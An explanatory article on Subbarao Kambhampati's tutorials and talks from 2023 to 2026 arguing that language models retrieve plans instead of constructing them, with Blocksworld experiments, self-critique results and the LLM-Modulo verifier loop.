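# Subbarao Kambhampati's tutorials and talks on language models and planning

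## The talks, their audiences and what a planning problem is

Subbarao Kambhampati is a professor of computer science at Arizona State University. He works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out which actions, in which order, will reach a goal. His curriculum vitae (Kambhampati, 2024) lists journal articles on planning from 1992 onwards and a term as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2016 to 2018. Since 2023 he has given tutorials and invited talks on whether large language models can plan. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and answers a prompt by continuing it.

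Kambhampati came to the subject after his group tested whether GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, could extract plans from written descriptions. It did well compared with methods built for that purpose. He told TechTalks, in an article that appears on the news site The Next Web, that the group then wondered whether GPT-3 could make simple plans of its own, and found it "pretty spectacularly bad". Meanwhile, a growing number of papers reported that LLMs can plan, mostly at conferences on machine learning and language processing, so a planning researcher who wanted to dispute them had to speak there.

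Kambhampati argues that LLMs cannot plan on their own but can help with planning when external verifiers or solvers check and correct what they propose. He made the same case with Valmeekam and six other co-authors in a 2024 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### The sequence of talks

The series began with a half-day tutorial for planning researchers, which Kambhampati gave with Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Lin Guan on 10 July 2023 at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) in Prague. The programme on his research group's web page for the event, Yochan Lab's *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning* (2023), already contains most of what he would present over the following year, including using LLMs as idea generators and sending criticism back to them as new prompts. The audience knew what a plan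 was but lacked "the needed background on LLMs", which the tutorial would supply, according to the conference listing, ICAPS's *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning* (2023).

The next tutorial was for a broader audience. AAAI (2024) scheduled it for the afternoon of 21 February 2024 in Vancouver, in a forum for researchers who want to explore disciplines outside their normal focus. Kambhampati presented it with his doctoral students Valmeekam and Guan. In the abstract, Yochan Lab promised a critical look at LLMs as planners in their own right and as assistants. It said LLMs have "fundamental limitations" with plans that normally require combinatorial search to resolve conflicts between subgoals.

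On 26 April 2024 he spoke at Google. On the first slide of *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), he thanks the company for four faculty research awards. On 22 July 2024 he gave a two-hour tutorial at ICML in Vienna, *Understanding the Role of Large Language Models in Planning*, this time as sole presenter. Its abstract on the ICML site mostly repeats the one from Vancouver. In February the partners proposed for the LLM were the "sound planners" of the planning community. By July they also included plan verifiers, simulators and unit testers, and the arrangement was called LLM-Modulo.

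The largest audience came three weeks later, at Kambhampati's keynote to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok. Underline's recording, *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* (2024), is dated 12 August 2024. Kambhampati (2024), in *A recording of my ACL 2024 keynote on LLMs and planning*, put the attendance at about 4,000. In that message, sent to a mailing list of planning researchers, he said he had been, in small part, their "ambassador" to the language-processing community.

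After 2024 the titles change along with the technology. On 25 March 2025 he lectured at Iowa State University. The Translational AI Center's announcement, *From LLMs To LRMs* (2025), describes a talk about newer methods for improving LLMs' reasoning and the misconceptions about them. An LRM, or large reasoning model, is an LLM trained further to write a long intermediate text before it answers. Kambhampati (2025) gave a half-hour keynote on 7 December at a workshop of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. On 26 April 2026 he gave the workshop talk *Humans & LLMs* (2026) at a third, ICLR.

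Kambhampati gave *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* (2026) at ICML 2026 in Seoul. The ICML listing gives the time as 6 p.m. Pacific time on 10 July, which was the morning of 11 July in Korea. The talk was part of a workshop on planning and language models, which had become a regular place for the two research communities to debate. Its organisers, LM4Plan (2026), called planning "one of the last bastions that remain standing" against the disruption that language models had brought to AI research. They also invited Noam Brown of OpenAI.

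### What he set out to do

The slides for the Vienna tutorial, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, give the fullest statement of purpose. In them, Kambhampati describes a "bidirectional ignorance". People who write papers on LLM planning often have no background in planning or reasoning, and the planning community is largely unaware of their work. He also criticizes the field's methods. Early papers trained sequence models from scratch on plans, but the field has since turned, he writes, into "a sort of ersatz natural science", in which researchers probe huge ready-made models to see what planning abilities they may already have.

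Kambhampati warns his listeners that the tutorial is "an opinionated perspective" informed by his own group's work, and that researchers "may well bristle" at how he classifies their papers. He says he wants to give people a point of view for reading the literature themselves, not to make up their minds for them. It seems right to read the slides as one party's case in a dispute, and to look elsewhere for the other side.

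### A planning problem, solved

Part of the dispute is about what "planning" means. In everyday use, a wedding to-do list is a plan. Kambhampati uses the word more strictly, to mean coming up with a course of action that achieves a given set of objectives. In the standard version of the task, the planner also starts with a description of every action available to it.

Kambhampati's usual test domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand restacks blocks on a table. The prompts on his slides for Google describe four actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

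| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty |
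| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; hand is empty | Hand holds X; Y is clear |

Now take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who used it to expose a weakness in the planning programs of the early 1970s. Kambhampati told his Google audience that LLMs, too, "seem to fall flat" on it. The shortest solution has six actions:

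1. Unstack C from A. This clears A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C. The lower half of the tower is now in place.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The difficulty arises when a planner handles the two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", one at a time. If it begins with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, which takes four actions. The hand must then take A off B before it can pick B up and place it on C. If the planner begins with B on C, it needs only two actions, because B and C are both clear. But this makes a tower with B at the top, C in the middle and A at the bottom, and the hand has to take B off C to free A. Either way the planner must undo the subgoal it has just achieved, and the whole job takes at least ten actions when six would be enough.

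The six-action plan avoids this by interleaving the subgoals. It first takes C off A so that A can be moved, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B. The interleaving is needed because of subgoal interaction, where the best way to achieve one part of the goal, taken alone, interferes with another part. In Blocksworld this only wastes some effort, because every action has another that reverses it. Kambhampati points out that planning matters most in environments without this property, where an agent can get permanently stuck.

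He also notes that planning in general is PSPACE-complete, even in the simplest standard formalism. Roughly, this means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Blocksworld is much easier. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up always works, and never takes more than twice the minimum number of actions. For the Sussman anomaly, this method produces the six actions above. Worst-case difficulty therefore doesn't explain why a system fails at Blocksworld, which is a good part of the reason such failures are embarrassing.

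### Verifiers, solvers and guarantees

For a program to work on such a problem, someone has to write it down formally. The standard language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. One part of a PDDL description, the domain, holds the actions. Another holds the particular starting state and goal. The first row of the table looks like this in PDDL:

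```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

Given a description like this, a verifier can check a plan mechanically. It starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, confirms that the preconditions hold and applies the effects. At the end it checks whether the goal is true. It would reject the tempting plan "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B" at the third action, because A is not clear. It can report that reason along with the rejection, which matters a great deal for the system that Kambhampati proposes.

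A verifier checks a plan it is given, while a solver, or planner, finds one by searching through possible sequences of actions. Kambhampati writes this relation as "Solver ≈ Verifier + Search". With three blocks the search is trivial, because the blocks and the hand can be in only 22 states. With ten blocks there are about 59 million ways to arrange them on the table, so a solver needs good guidance about where to look.

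Planning researchers want a solver to be sound, meaning that every plan it outputs is correct, and complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property is much use alone. A program that never outputs anything is sound, and one that prints every possible sequence of actions is complete, because any correct plan will be somewhere in its output. Adding a verifier that lets only correct plans through makes the second program sound as well, but it is still far too slow for large problems.

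Kambhampati counts a plan as a success if it works, even if it includes unnecessary actions. In one of the slides for Google, GPT-4 starts with four blocks in two piles, red on blue and yellow on orange, and has to get orange onto red. It moves yellow to the table, moves red to the table as well, and then puts orange on red. Kambhampati marks the answer a success, although red was already clear and the two actions used to move it were unnecessary.

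The Vienna slides include an unsolvable variant of the Sussman anomaly that was given to GPT-4o. The blocks and the goal are the same, but C must not move. A is stuck under C, so the hand can only move B, and B can only be on the table, in the hand or on top of C. A complete solver would check those three states and report that there is no plan. GPT-4o offered answers anyway, and Kambhampati labels their faults as hallucinations of the specification, the physics and the goal.

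Kambhampati does not claim that the solver is better in every respect. Its guarantees hold only for the model it is given. If the PDDL leaves out the fact that two of the blocks are glued together, a sound solver will produce a plan that is correct for the model but fails with the real blocks. A solver also accepts only problems that its formal language can express, and the user has to know whether theirs qualifies. GPT-4o accepted the puzzle as a single sentence of English, and it would also have accepted a request to plan a wedding or a trip to Vienna, but Kambhampati would object in each case that the answer comes with no guarantee.

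## The argument that language models retrieve plans and do not construct them

Kambhampati starts his argument by describing LLMs as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it by estimating Pr(Wₙ | W₁ … Wₙ₋₁). A bigram model (n = 2) uses only the previous word, and anyone can build one by counting word pairs in a large collection of text. By his reckoning, the original ChatGPT is a 3,001-gram model because it predicts each word from the previous 3,000.

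Nobody could build that model by counting. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, there are 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ possible prefixes, or roughly 10¹⁴⁰⁹⁷, and the same 3,000 words will almost never appear twice. An LLM replaces the table of counts with a function that has about 175 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the table has entries. The function therefore has to treat similar sequences alike, and it gives some probability to continuations that never appeared in the training text. Kambhampati attributes generalization to this compression. It also means that an LLM's output comes with no guarantees, because the function only approximates even the text it was trained on.

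*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) calls what LLMs do "approximate retrieval". A database lookup returns records that exactly match a query, and a web search returns records that resemble the query, unchanged. An LLM instead generates a likely completion word by word, which need not match anything in its training text. On this view, everything an LLM generates is a hallucination, though some of it happens to be true.

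The n-gram description is accurate, but it covers only a model's input and output. A program that took in text, ran a planner internally and then gave probabilities for the next word would also be an n-gram model in this sense. Kambhampati seems to accept that the matter is open in principle. In the Vienna slides he says that how far LLMs have a robust internal model of the world is a "big unresolved question", and that with such a model they could guess a plan, check it and try again. He claims that there is "little a priori reason" to expect planning from LLMs, and the rest of his argument has to come from evidence about what they do.

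### Style, correctness and stored conclusions

Kambhampati explains the fluency of LLMs by distinguishing style from correctness. Style is a property of a distribution. A text has the style of a legal contract if it resembles other contracts, and LLMs learn this resemblance. Correctness is a property of each instance, so someone has to check each one. He thinks LLMs have reversed the long-held intuition that style is harder than correctness and that good style is a sign of good content.

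In Blocksworld, for example, the plan "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B" works if all three blocks start on the table but fails in the Sussman problem, where C starts on A. The text of the plan is the same in both cases, so its resemblance to other plans cannot show whether it works.

Still, the distinction supports a weaker conclusion than "LLMs can't plan". A system that perfectly predicted the text of solved Blocksworld problems would have to produce correct plans, because the text contains them. Learning from a distribution doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct, but it doesn't rule out a high rate of correct answers.

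Kambhampati suspects that when LLMs answer reasoning questions correctly, they are often retrieving a stored conclusion. The web contains basic facts and many conclusions that people have already deduced from them. He compares this to the old interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first time anyone asked it, the answer may have revealed something about the candidate's analytical skill, but now it mostly reveals whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. An LLM has been trained on more of those lists than any person has read, and nobody knows everything in its training text.

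An LLM might also find a shortcut. Kambhampati's example is random 3-SAT, where the task is to determine whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Programs solve these problems by systematic search, for instance with the Davis-Putnam procedure. For random problems, however, the number of conditions per variable is usually enough to predict the answer. The answer is nearly always yes when this ratio is low and nearly always no when it is high, with a sharp switch at about 4.27. Kambhampati suggests that a learner trained on a "gazillion" random instances would be more likely to pick up this ratio than to discover Davis-Putnam.

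Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, ran a test much like this one. They generated about 5,000 random formulas, none with more than ten variables, and turned them into puzzles about ordering food for a group with likes and dislikes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold, but near it they found a correct order only about 10% of the time. This is roughly what Kambhampati would expect. The exception was DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model that writes at length before answering. It did better on the hard problems than the others did on the easy ones, and its intermediate text showed signs of a tree search with backtracking.

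### Whether a problem's difficulty matters

An LLM also spends constant time on each token (a word or piece of a word), so in Kambhampati's view the computational complexity of a problem has "no bearing" on the LLM's guess at an answer. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether a computer program will ever halt, but an LLM can answer yes or no to that question as fast as it can say whether 7 is odd.

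He is right about the speed if the answer has a fixed length. But he also says that complexity has no impact on an LLM's ability to guess the answer, and the 3-SAT results count against that, because accuracy fell sharply on the harder problems. An LLM that only guessed could show the same drop, since hard formulas tend to have few solutions and Hazra and colleagues found that ordinary LLMs did better on formulas with more solutions. Even then, difficulty would affect the LLM's chance of guessing correctly.

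The speed argument also has a limit, which complexity theorists have worked out in some detail. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results for the transformer, the network design behind essentially all current LLMs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a signal passes through the same number of steps however long the input is. The arithmetic within each layer does grow with the input, so "constant time" is a simplification. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that must answer at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with the help of majority-vote gates.

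The picture changes when the transformer may write intermediate text and read it back.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Only problems solvable in time n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

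The proofs for the last two rows use the text as memory. Each new token records one step of a simulated computer, and the transformer reconstructs the rest from the tokens it has already written. Theorists believe that polynomial time covers far more than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

The constant-time argument therefore holds only if the LLM answers immediately, without writing out intermediate steps that can grow in number with the problem. Kambhampati remarks in his slides that asking LLMs to "pause" changes nothing. That may be true of an idle pause, but it isn't true of writing down partial results. Polynomially many steps would presumably still be too few for planning in general, which is PSPACE-complete, but they are enough for the simple method that always works in Blocksworld.

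None of this means that actual LLMs have learned to use the extra steps, which has to be tested by experiment. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) say in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that their results concern what a transformer could express, and do not directly imply that it can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

### Blocksworld under other names

Kambhampati's main experiments are from 2023 and are now out of date. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) generated 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and described the rules to each LLM in plain English. They ran each model once, with the randomness in its output turned off, and a program checked the plans. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 problems (1%), GPT-3.5 solved 37 (6%) and GPT-4 solved 206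 (34%).

GPT-4's score could mean that it had begun to plan, or that it had more text about stacking blocks to draw on. To find out which, the group renamed the actions without changing the logic. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", "put down" became "succumb" and "stack" became "overcome". In this Mystery Blocksworld, the six-action solution to the Sussman problem is: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B. An ordinary planning program works just as well with these names. Drew McDermott had introduced disguises like this into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that competing planners did not depend on particular domains.

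The table shows how many of GPT-4's 600 plans were correct, with percentages calculated from the counts. Kambhampati's slides and the published paper both give 210 out of 600 as 34.6%, but the correct figure is 35%.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 (35.0%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| One example | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) | 12 (2.0%) |
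| One example, in PDDL | 75 (12.5%) | 17 (2.8%) | not reported |
| One example, annotated step by step | 214 (35.7%) | 54 (9.0%) | not reported |
| One example, with translation back to blocks | not applicable | 60 (10.0%) | not reported |

The drop from 206 to 26 is the strongest evidence in the 2024 talks. It is hard to see why changing the names would hurt a system that worked from the stated rules. The PDDL row also supports the argument. GPT-4 did much worse with PDDL than with English, even though PDDL states the problem more precisely and keeps the familiar names.

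In the last row, the prompt explained that "province" meant "clear", that "attack" meant "pick up", and so on, and suggested thinking in terms of blocks and translating back at the end. Kambhampati expected a score close to the one for ordinary Blocksworld, but it was 60. GPT-4 may have fallen short because it had no room to write out a translation. The Blocksworld prompt on his slides leads straight into the plan, and this explanation would hold only if the Mystery prompts did the same. With the annotated prompt, GPT-4 wrote down the state before and after each action and its score rose only from 26 to 54, which is at least partial evidence against this explanation.

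People did better on the ordinary problems. Of 50 participants given one each, 39 (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The only study of people on the Mystery version is a preliminary one that Kambhampati (2024) presented in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, a talk at Google. Five people each attempted one problem for $10, plus a $15 bonus for solving it, and all five succeeded. He takes this to show that humans have a "System 2", Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking, and that they can be paid to use it.

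The study had only five participants, and even if the true success rate were 55%, all five would succeed about one time in twenty. The result makes it unlikely that people fail at Mystery Blocksworld as often as GPT-4 did, but it can't establish that they are reliable at it or that the new names made it no harder for them. The bonus suggests that the names did require some extra effort.

GPT-4o's invalid answers to the impossible version of the Sussman problem, in which C may not move, also fit the retrieval account. The original problem is a textbook classic, and the added condition changes only a few words of the question but completely changes the answer. This evidence is anecdotal but telling.

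### Advice in the prompt, and training on plans

A defender of LLMs might say that GPT-4 only needed to be told how to solve such problems. This is the idea of chain-of-thought prompting, which gives an LLM worked examples with intermediate steps so that it writes similar steps before its own answer. Kambhampati agrees that such examples add knowledge. What he wants to know is how general the knowledge can be, and he describes four set-ups that run from general to very specific:

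1. The examples show how to check any plan in any domain, by stepping through the actions and confirming that each one is possible.
2. They teach a method for Blocksworld, which is to put every block on the table and then build the tower.
3. They teach the same method, but only for problems where all the blocks start on the table.
4. In addition, the tower is always in alphabetical order.

Going down the list, the human does more of the work and leaves less for the LLM to figure out. Kambhampati's group found worthwhile gains only when the advice was very specific to the type of problem, and even these gains shrank quickly once the tower was taller than those in the examples. A person who understood the method in the second set-up could apply it to a tower of any height.

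The alphabetical case went much better in a small test that Kambhampati reported at Google. With two worked examples, the LLM built all 12 alphabetical towers, which ranged from 4 to 15 blocks. In a companion task, it took towers apart correctly 59 times out of 60. He finds this unsurprising because LLMs are "great at mimicking patterns". That explanation seems fair for the alphabetical towers, where the plans differ only in length. It is less obviously right for the unstacking, because those towers were in random order and the LLM had to work out from the description which block came next.

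*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) offers a rival explanation for the weakness of chain-of-thought prompting, which is that worked examples usually go straight from problem to answer, whereas planning often requires exploring several paths and backtracking from mistakes. In the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic on four numbers to make 24, major LLMs copied the style of the examples and often got the answer wrong. If this explanation is right, some of the failures result from what the examples taught.

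Fine-tuning, or further training on solved problems, gave a larger improvement. Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 800 Blocksworld problems with correct plans and kept another 200 for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, or 20%, while GPT-3 had solved only 6 with an example in the prompt. They describe the effect of fine-tuning as limited, which is true only in absolute terms.

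Kambhampati does not deny that more training data might raise the score further, but he objects that fine-tuning turns planning into memory, much as a person who practises a task enough stops having to think about it. He mocks the procedure as "LLaMAI", in which researchers have an ordinary planner solve a trillion Blocksworld problems, train an LLM on the solutions and, if it then guesses one right, write a paper about it. His point is that the procedure requires a planner that already exists.

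### Other people's positive results

Kambhampati distinguishes two things that people call planning. The first is knowing what actions exist, what they do and what the usual recipes are. The second is assembling them into a plan whose parts don't interfere with one another. He says LLMs are good at the first, and that many papers in which they appear to plan mistake it for the second.

Wedding plans are Kambhampati's standard example. The web is full of them, they are too abstract for anyone to execute line by line, and readers silently fill in whatever is missing. Other papers use tasks whose subgoals hardly interact, such as a stacking problem with all but one block already in place. Such plans can disappoint people who try to use them. He points to travel guidebooks, mostly extracted from LLMs, whose buyers mistook them for usable plans.

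His own group's data complicate this a little. They re-marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under very lenient rules, by which any action was possible at any time and nothing that became true ever stopped being true. Under these rules subgoals can't interfere with each other, and a plan fails only if it never achieves some part of the goal. About 39% of the plans still failed according to Valmeekam and colleagues, or about 25% according to Kambhampati's slides. Either way, a good share of GPT-4's errors had nothing to do with interactions between subgoals, and plans that never achieve part of the goal are poor even as recipes.

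In other studies, a person prompts the LLM repeatedly until the plan is right. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was reacting to small, unconscious movements by its questioner, who knew the answer. A person who knows the correct plan can unintentionally steer an LLM in the same way, by objecting to bad plans and stopping at a good one. Any credit then belongs to the person, and the method is of little use to people who can't recognize a correct plan. One remedy is to have a program do the prompting, since a program gives no unintended hints.

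When people say that the right plan is usually among an LLM's first several attempts, he similarly replies that somebody still has to pick it out. Coding assistants have a programmer watching and an interpreter that reports errors, and they were trained on cleaner material, because people don't usually publish code that doesn't work.

The group also examined one positive result. ReAct, a prompting method in which an LLM alternates between written thoughts and actions, had done well on simulated household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. With the standard prompt, one version of GPT-3.5 succeeded on 54% of these tasks. When the examples in the prompt all came from a different kind of task, such as cleaning an object when the task was to heat one, the rate was about 5%. This is better evidence than the general remarks about wedding plans because it shows what a specific success depended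 on.

### Whether any result could count against the account

Kambhampati explains most of LLMs' successes at planning as retrieval or imitation. If an LLM solves a familiar problem, the solution may have been in its training text. If it solves new ones after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has converted the task into retrieval, and if it extends worked examples to taller towers, it is mimicking a pattern. He also counts failures as support. When GPT-4 still did badly on Mystery Blocksworld after a verifier had pointed out its errors, he called this "further evidence" of approximate retrieval. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but together they leave very few results that could count against his account.

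One problem with the argument is its definition of retrieval. The group generated its problems at random, so GPT-4 had probably not seen exact copies of most of the 206 it solved. Kambhampati doesn't consider this an objection, because approximate retrieval needn't reproduce any stored text. But if retrieval can include putting together a new plan that works, it is hard to say how it differs from constructing one, except that it is less reliable.

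The renaming test is a stronger argument because its results could contradict the retrieval claim. Valmeekam and colleagues write that reasoning "should be robust to name change", so an LLM that did as well with unfamiliar names as with blocks, including on problems larger than any in its examples, would count against them. The names would have to be new each time, since the group has published the attack-and-feast version and later models may have trained on it. Kambhampati could still say that such an LLM had merely retrieved a more abstract pattern, but that would be a dispute about the meaning of "retrieval" and would matter little to someone who just wanted a working plan.

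## External verifiers and the LLM-Modulo design

Kambhampati wants an LLM's plans to be checked by something outside the LLM. Many researchers expected LLMs to be able to check their own plans, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, as in Sudoku. Kambhampati objects that this is true of programs that search systematically, whereas an LLM doing approximate retrieval is guessing both when it writes a plan and when it checks one.

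### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested self-critique on tasks whose answers a program can check. The tasks were the Game of 24, both versions of Blocksworld, and graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Each task had 100 problems. GPT-4 proposed an answer, and the system then used a separate prompt to have GPT-4 judge whether the answer was correct and, if not, explain what was wrong. If GPT-4 approved the answer, the system returned it. Otherwise the system prompted GPT-4 again with the criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds.

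In other runs they used a sound verifier to judge the answers and varied how much feedback it gave. They also tried giving no feedback and repeating the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Set-up | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticizes itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
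| Verifier says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Verifier reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Verifier reports every error | not applicable | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Same prompt, up to 15 samples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Same prompt, up to 25 samples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks but raised it from 40% to 55% on the fourth, Blocksworld. In his slides, Kambhampati says only that performance decreases.

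The damage came mostly from GPT-4 rejecting good answers. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. Rejecting every colouring would have been more accurate than GPT-4's judgements (76% against 72%). Its criticisms were also poor. In graph colouring, it often cited links that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

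With a sound verifier, every score rose. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a reliable way to pick the right one, and that the content of the criticism matters little. The results support this for three of the tasks. In Blocksworld, the score was 87% when the feedback named the first error, 60% when it said only that the answer was wrong, and 72% with 25 fresh samples, so the content of the criticism seems to have helped. Fresh samples cost less to run, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

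Kambhampati offers two explanations for other researchers' reports that self-critique works. Some studies used tasks such as creative writing, where there is no formal way to check a criticism, so poor criticism is hard to detect. Others used familiar material such as school word problems. The web contains many typical mistakes on these problems along with their corrections, and an LLM can retrieve a correction as easily as an answer.

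Neither explanation fits a later result from Google DeepMind very well. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on the Arizona group's 600 Blocksworld problems, with 16 solved examples in the prompt. Self-critique, with a majority vote over five critiques, raised its score from 49.8% to 89.3%. With a true verifier in the same loop, it scored 91.5%. On a version of Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with the true verifier.

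Most of the improvement came from the wording of the critique prompt. The prompt told the LLM to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state, as a verifier program does. On problems with up to seven blocks, this raised accuracy from about 56% to 80%. A prompt that only asked the LLM to verify the plan by chain of thought raised accuracy to just 57.5%.

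After this, the general claim that LLMs cannot verify plans is hard to maintain. The case for an external check now rests more on guarantees. The most common remaining error in Bohnet and colleagues' system was accepting a wrong plan, and a user cannot tell which accepted plans are wrong. A true verifier also did clearly better on the larger Blocksworld problems, with 92.7% against 79.5%.

### How the loop works

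Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a system in which the LLM guesses and other components check. The name comes from "SAT modulo theories", a family of methods that combine a general logic solver with specialist ones. The loop runs as follows:

1. The user specifies the problem, and the LLM may help to fill in missing details.
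2. The LLM proposes a candidate plan.
3. Reformatting modules, which can also be LLMs, translate the candidate into whatever form each critic needs.
4. A bank of critics examines it. One might check that every action is possible, another that the plan stays within its budget.
5. If any critic objects, a controller pools the criticisms into a single new prompt. It may also alter the prompt to push the LLM towards a different kind of plan.
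6. The LLM tries again. The loop ends when every correctness critic accepts the plan or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

Correctness critics enforce hard constraints. For a problem in PDDL, the obvious choice is the verifier VAL. Style critics judge whether people would like the plan. A trip from Phoenix to Vienna partly on foot and partly by bicycle may be correct, but few travellers would want it. Kambhampati lets LLMs act as style critics because they have learned a lot about what people usually prefer, but they are far from reliable even at this. His group tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on videos of robots behaving badly. It caught 69% of the undesirable behaviour, and only 62% of its criticisms were valid.

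Critics also differ in how much feedback they give. For the Sussman plan that leaves C on top of A, a binary critic would return only "try again". A more informative one would report that A is not clear, and a constructive one might suggest moving C to the table first.

Outside the loop, the LLM can also help list the critics that a task needs and can draft the PDDL domain description that a correctness critic uses. In the procedure on Kambhampati's Google slides, the LLM writes the description one action at a time, a program reports syntax errors, and a human expert reports factual errors. In one example, the draft allowed the robot to heat only food that it could pick up. The expert pointed out that this condition was unnecessary, and the LLM had to revise the draft.

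The design leaves that kind of correction to people. Experts approve the domain model once per domain, and users clarify what they want once per problem. Nobody has to tell the LLM what to fix in the inner loop, which would take too much time and invite the Clever Hans effect. There is also some evidence that people gain little from an LLM's raw suggestions. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 48 people a Blocksworld problem with GPT-4's plan as a suggestion, and 33 of them (69%) produced a valid plan. Of 49 people without a suggestion, 39 (80%) did. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that the plans helped.

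### What repeated attempts can achieve

The system is sound if its correctness critics are, however unreliable the LLM is, because it outputs only plans they accept. Completeness depends on the LLM, since the critics can only choose among the plans it proposes. If it never proposes a correct one, the loop runs out of rounds and returns nothing, as it also does when a problem has no solution. A sound critic would have rejected GPT-4o's invalid answers to the impossible Sussman problem, but the loop could not have established that the problem was impossible.

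A simple formula shows how much depends on the generator. Suppose an LLM has probability p of solving a given problem on each try, its tries are independent, and a sound verifier recognizes any correct plan. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a success rate of 35%, roughly GPT-4's rate in Blocksworld, four independent tries have about an 82% chance (1 − 0.65⁴) of producing at least one correct plan. At 1/600, its rate in Mystery Blocksworld without an example, 150 tries have only about a 22% chance, and reaching 82% would take more than a thousand.

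This formula is only an illustration. It forecasts poorly because it treats a success rate across many problems as if it were the chance of solving each one. An LLM that always solved the easiest 35% and never solved the rest would gain nothing from retrying. In Stechly and colleagues' sampling experiments, the single-attempt score on Blocksworld was 40%. From that score, the formula predicts that 15 samples would solve practically every problem, but they solved 68%. In Mystery Blocksworld, it predicts 46%, but the actual figure was 9%.

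Back-prompting tries to improve on blind repetition by telling the LLM what went wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on problems that GPT-4 had already failed, 50 from each domain, using feedback from VAL for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%) and 35 of those in Logistics (70%), a domain about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The successful cases needed between three and four rounds of feedback on average. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 5 of the 50, after an average of seven rounds.

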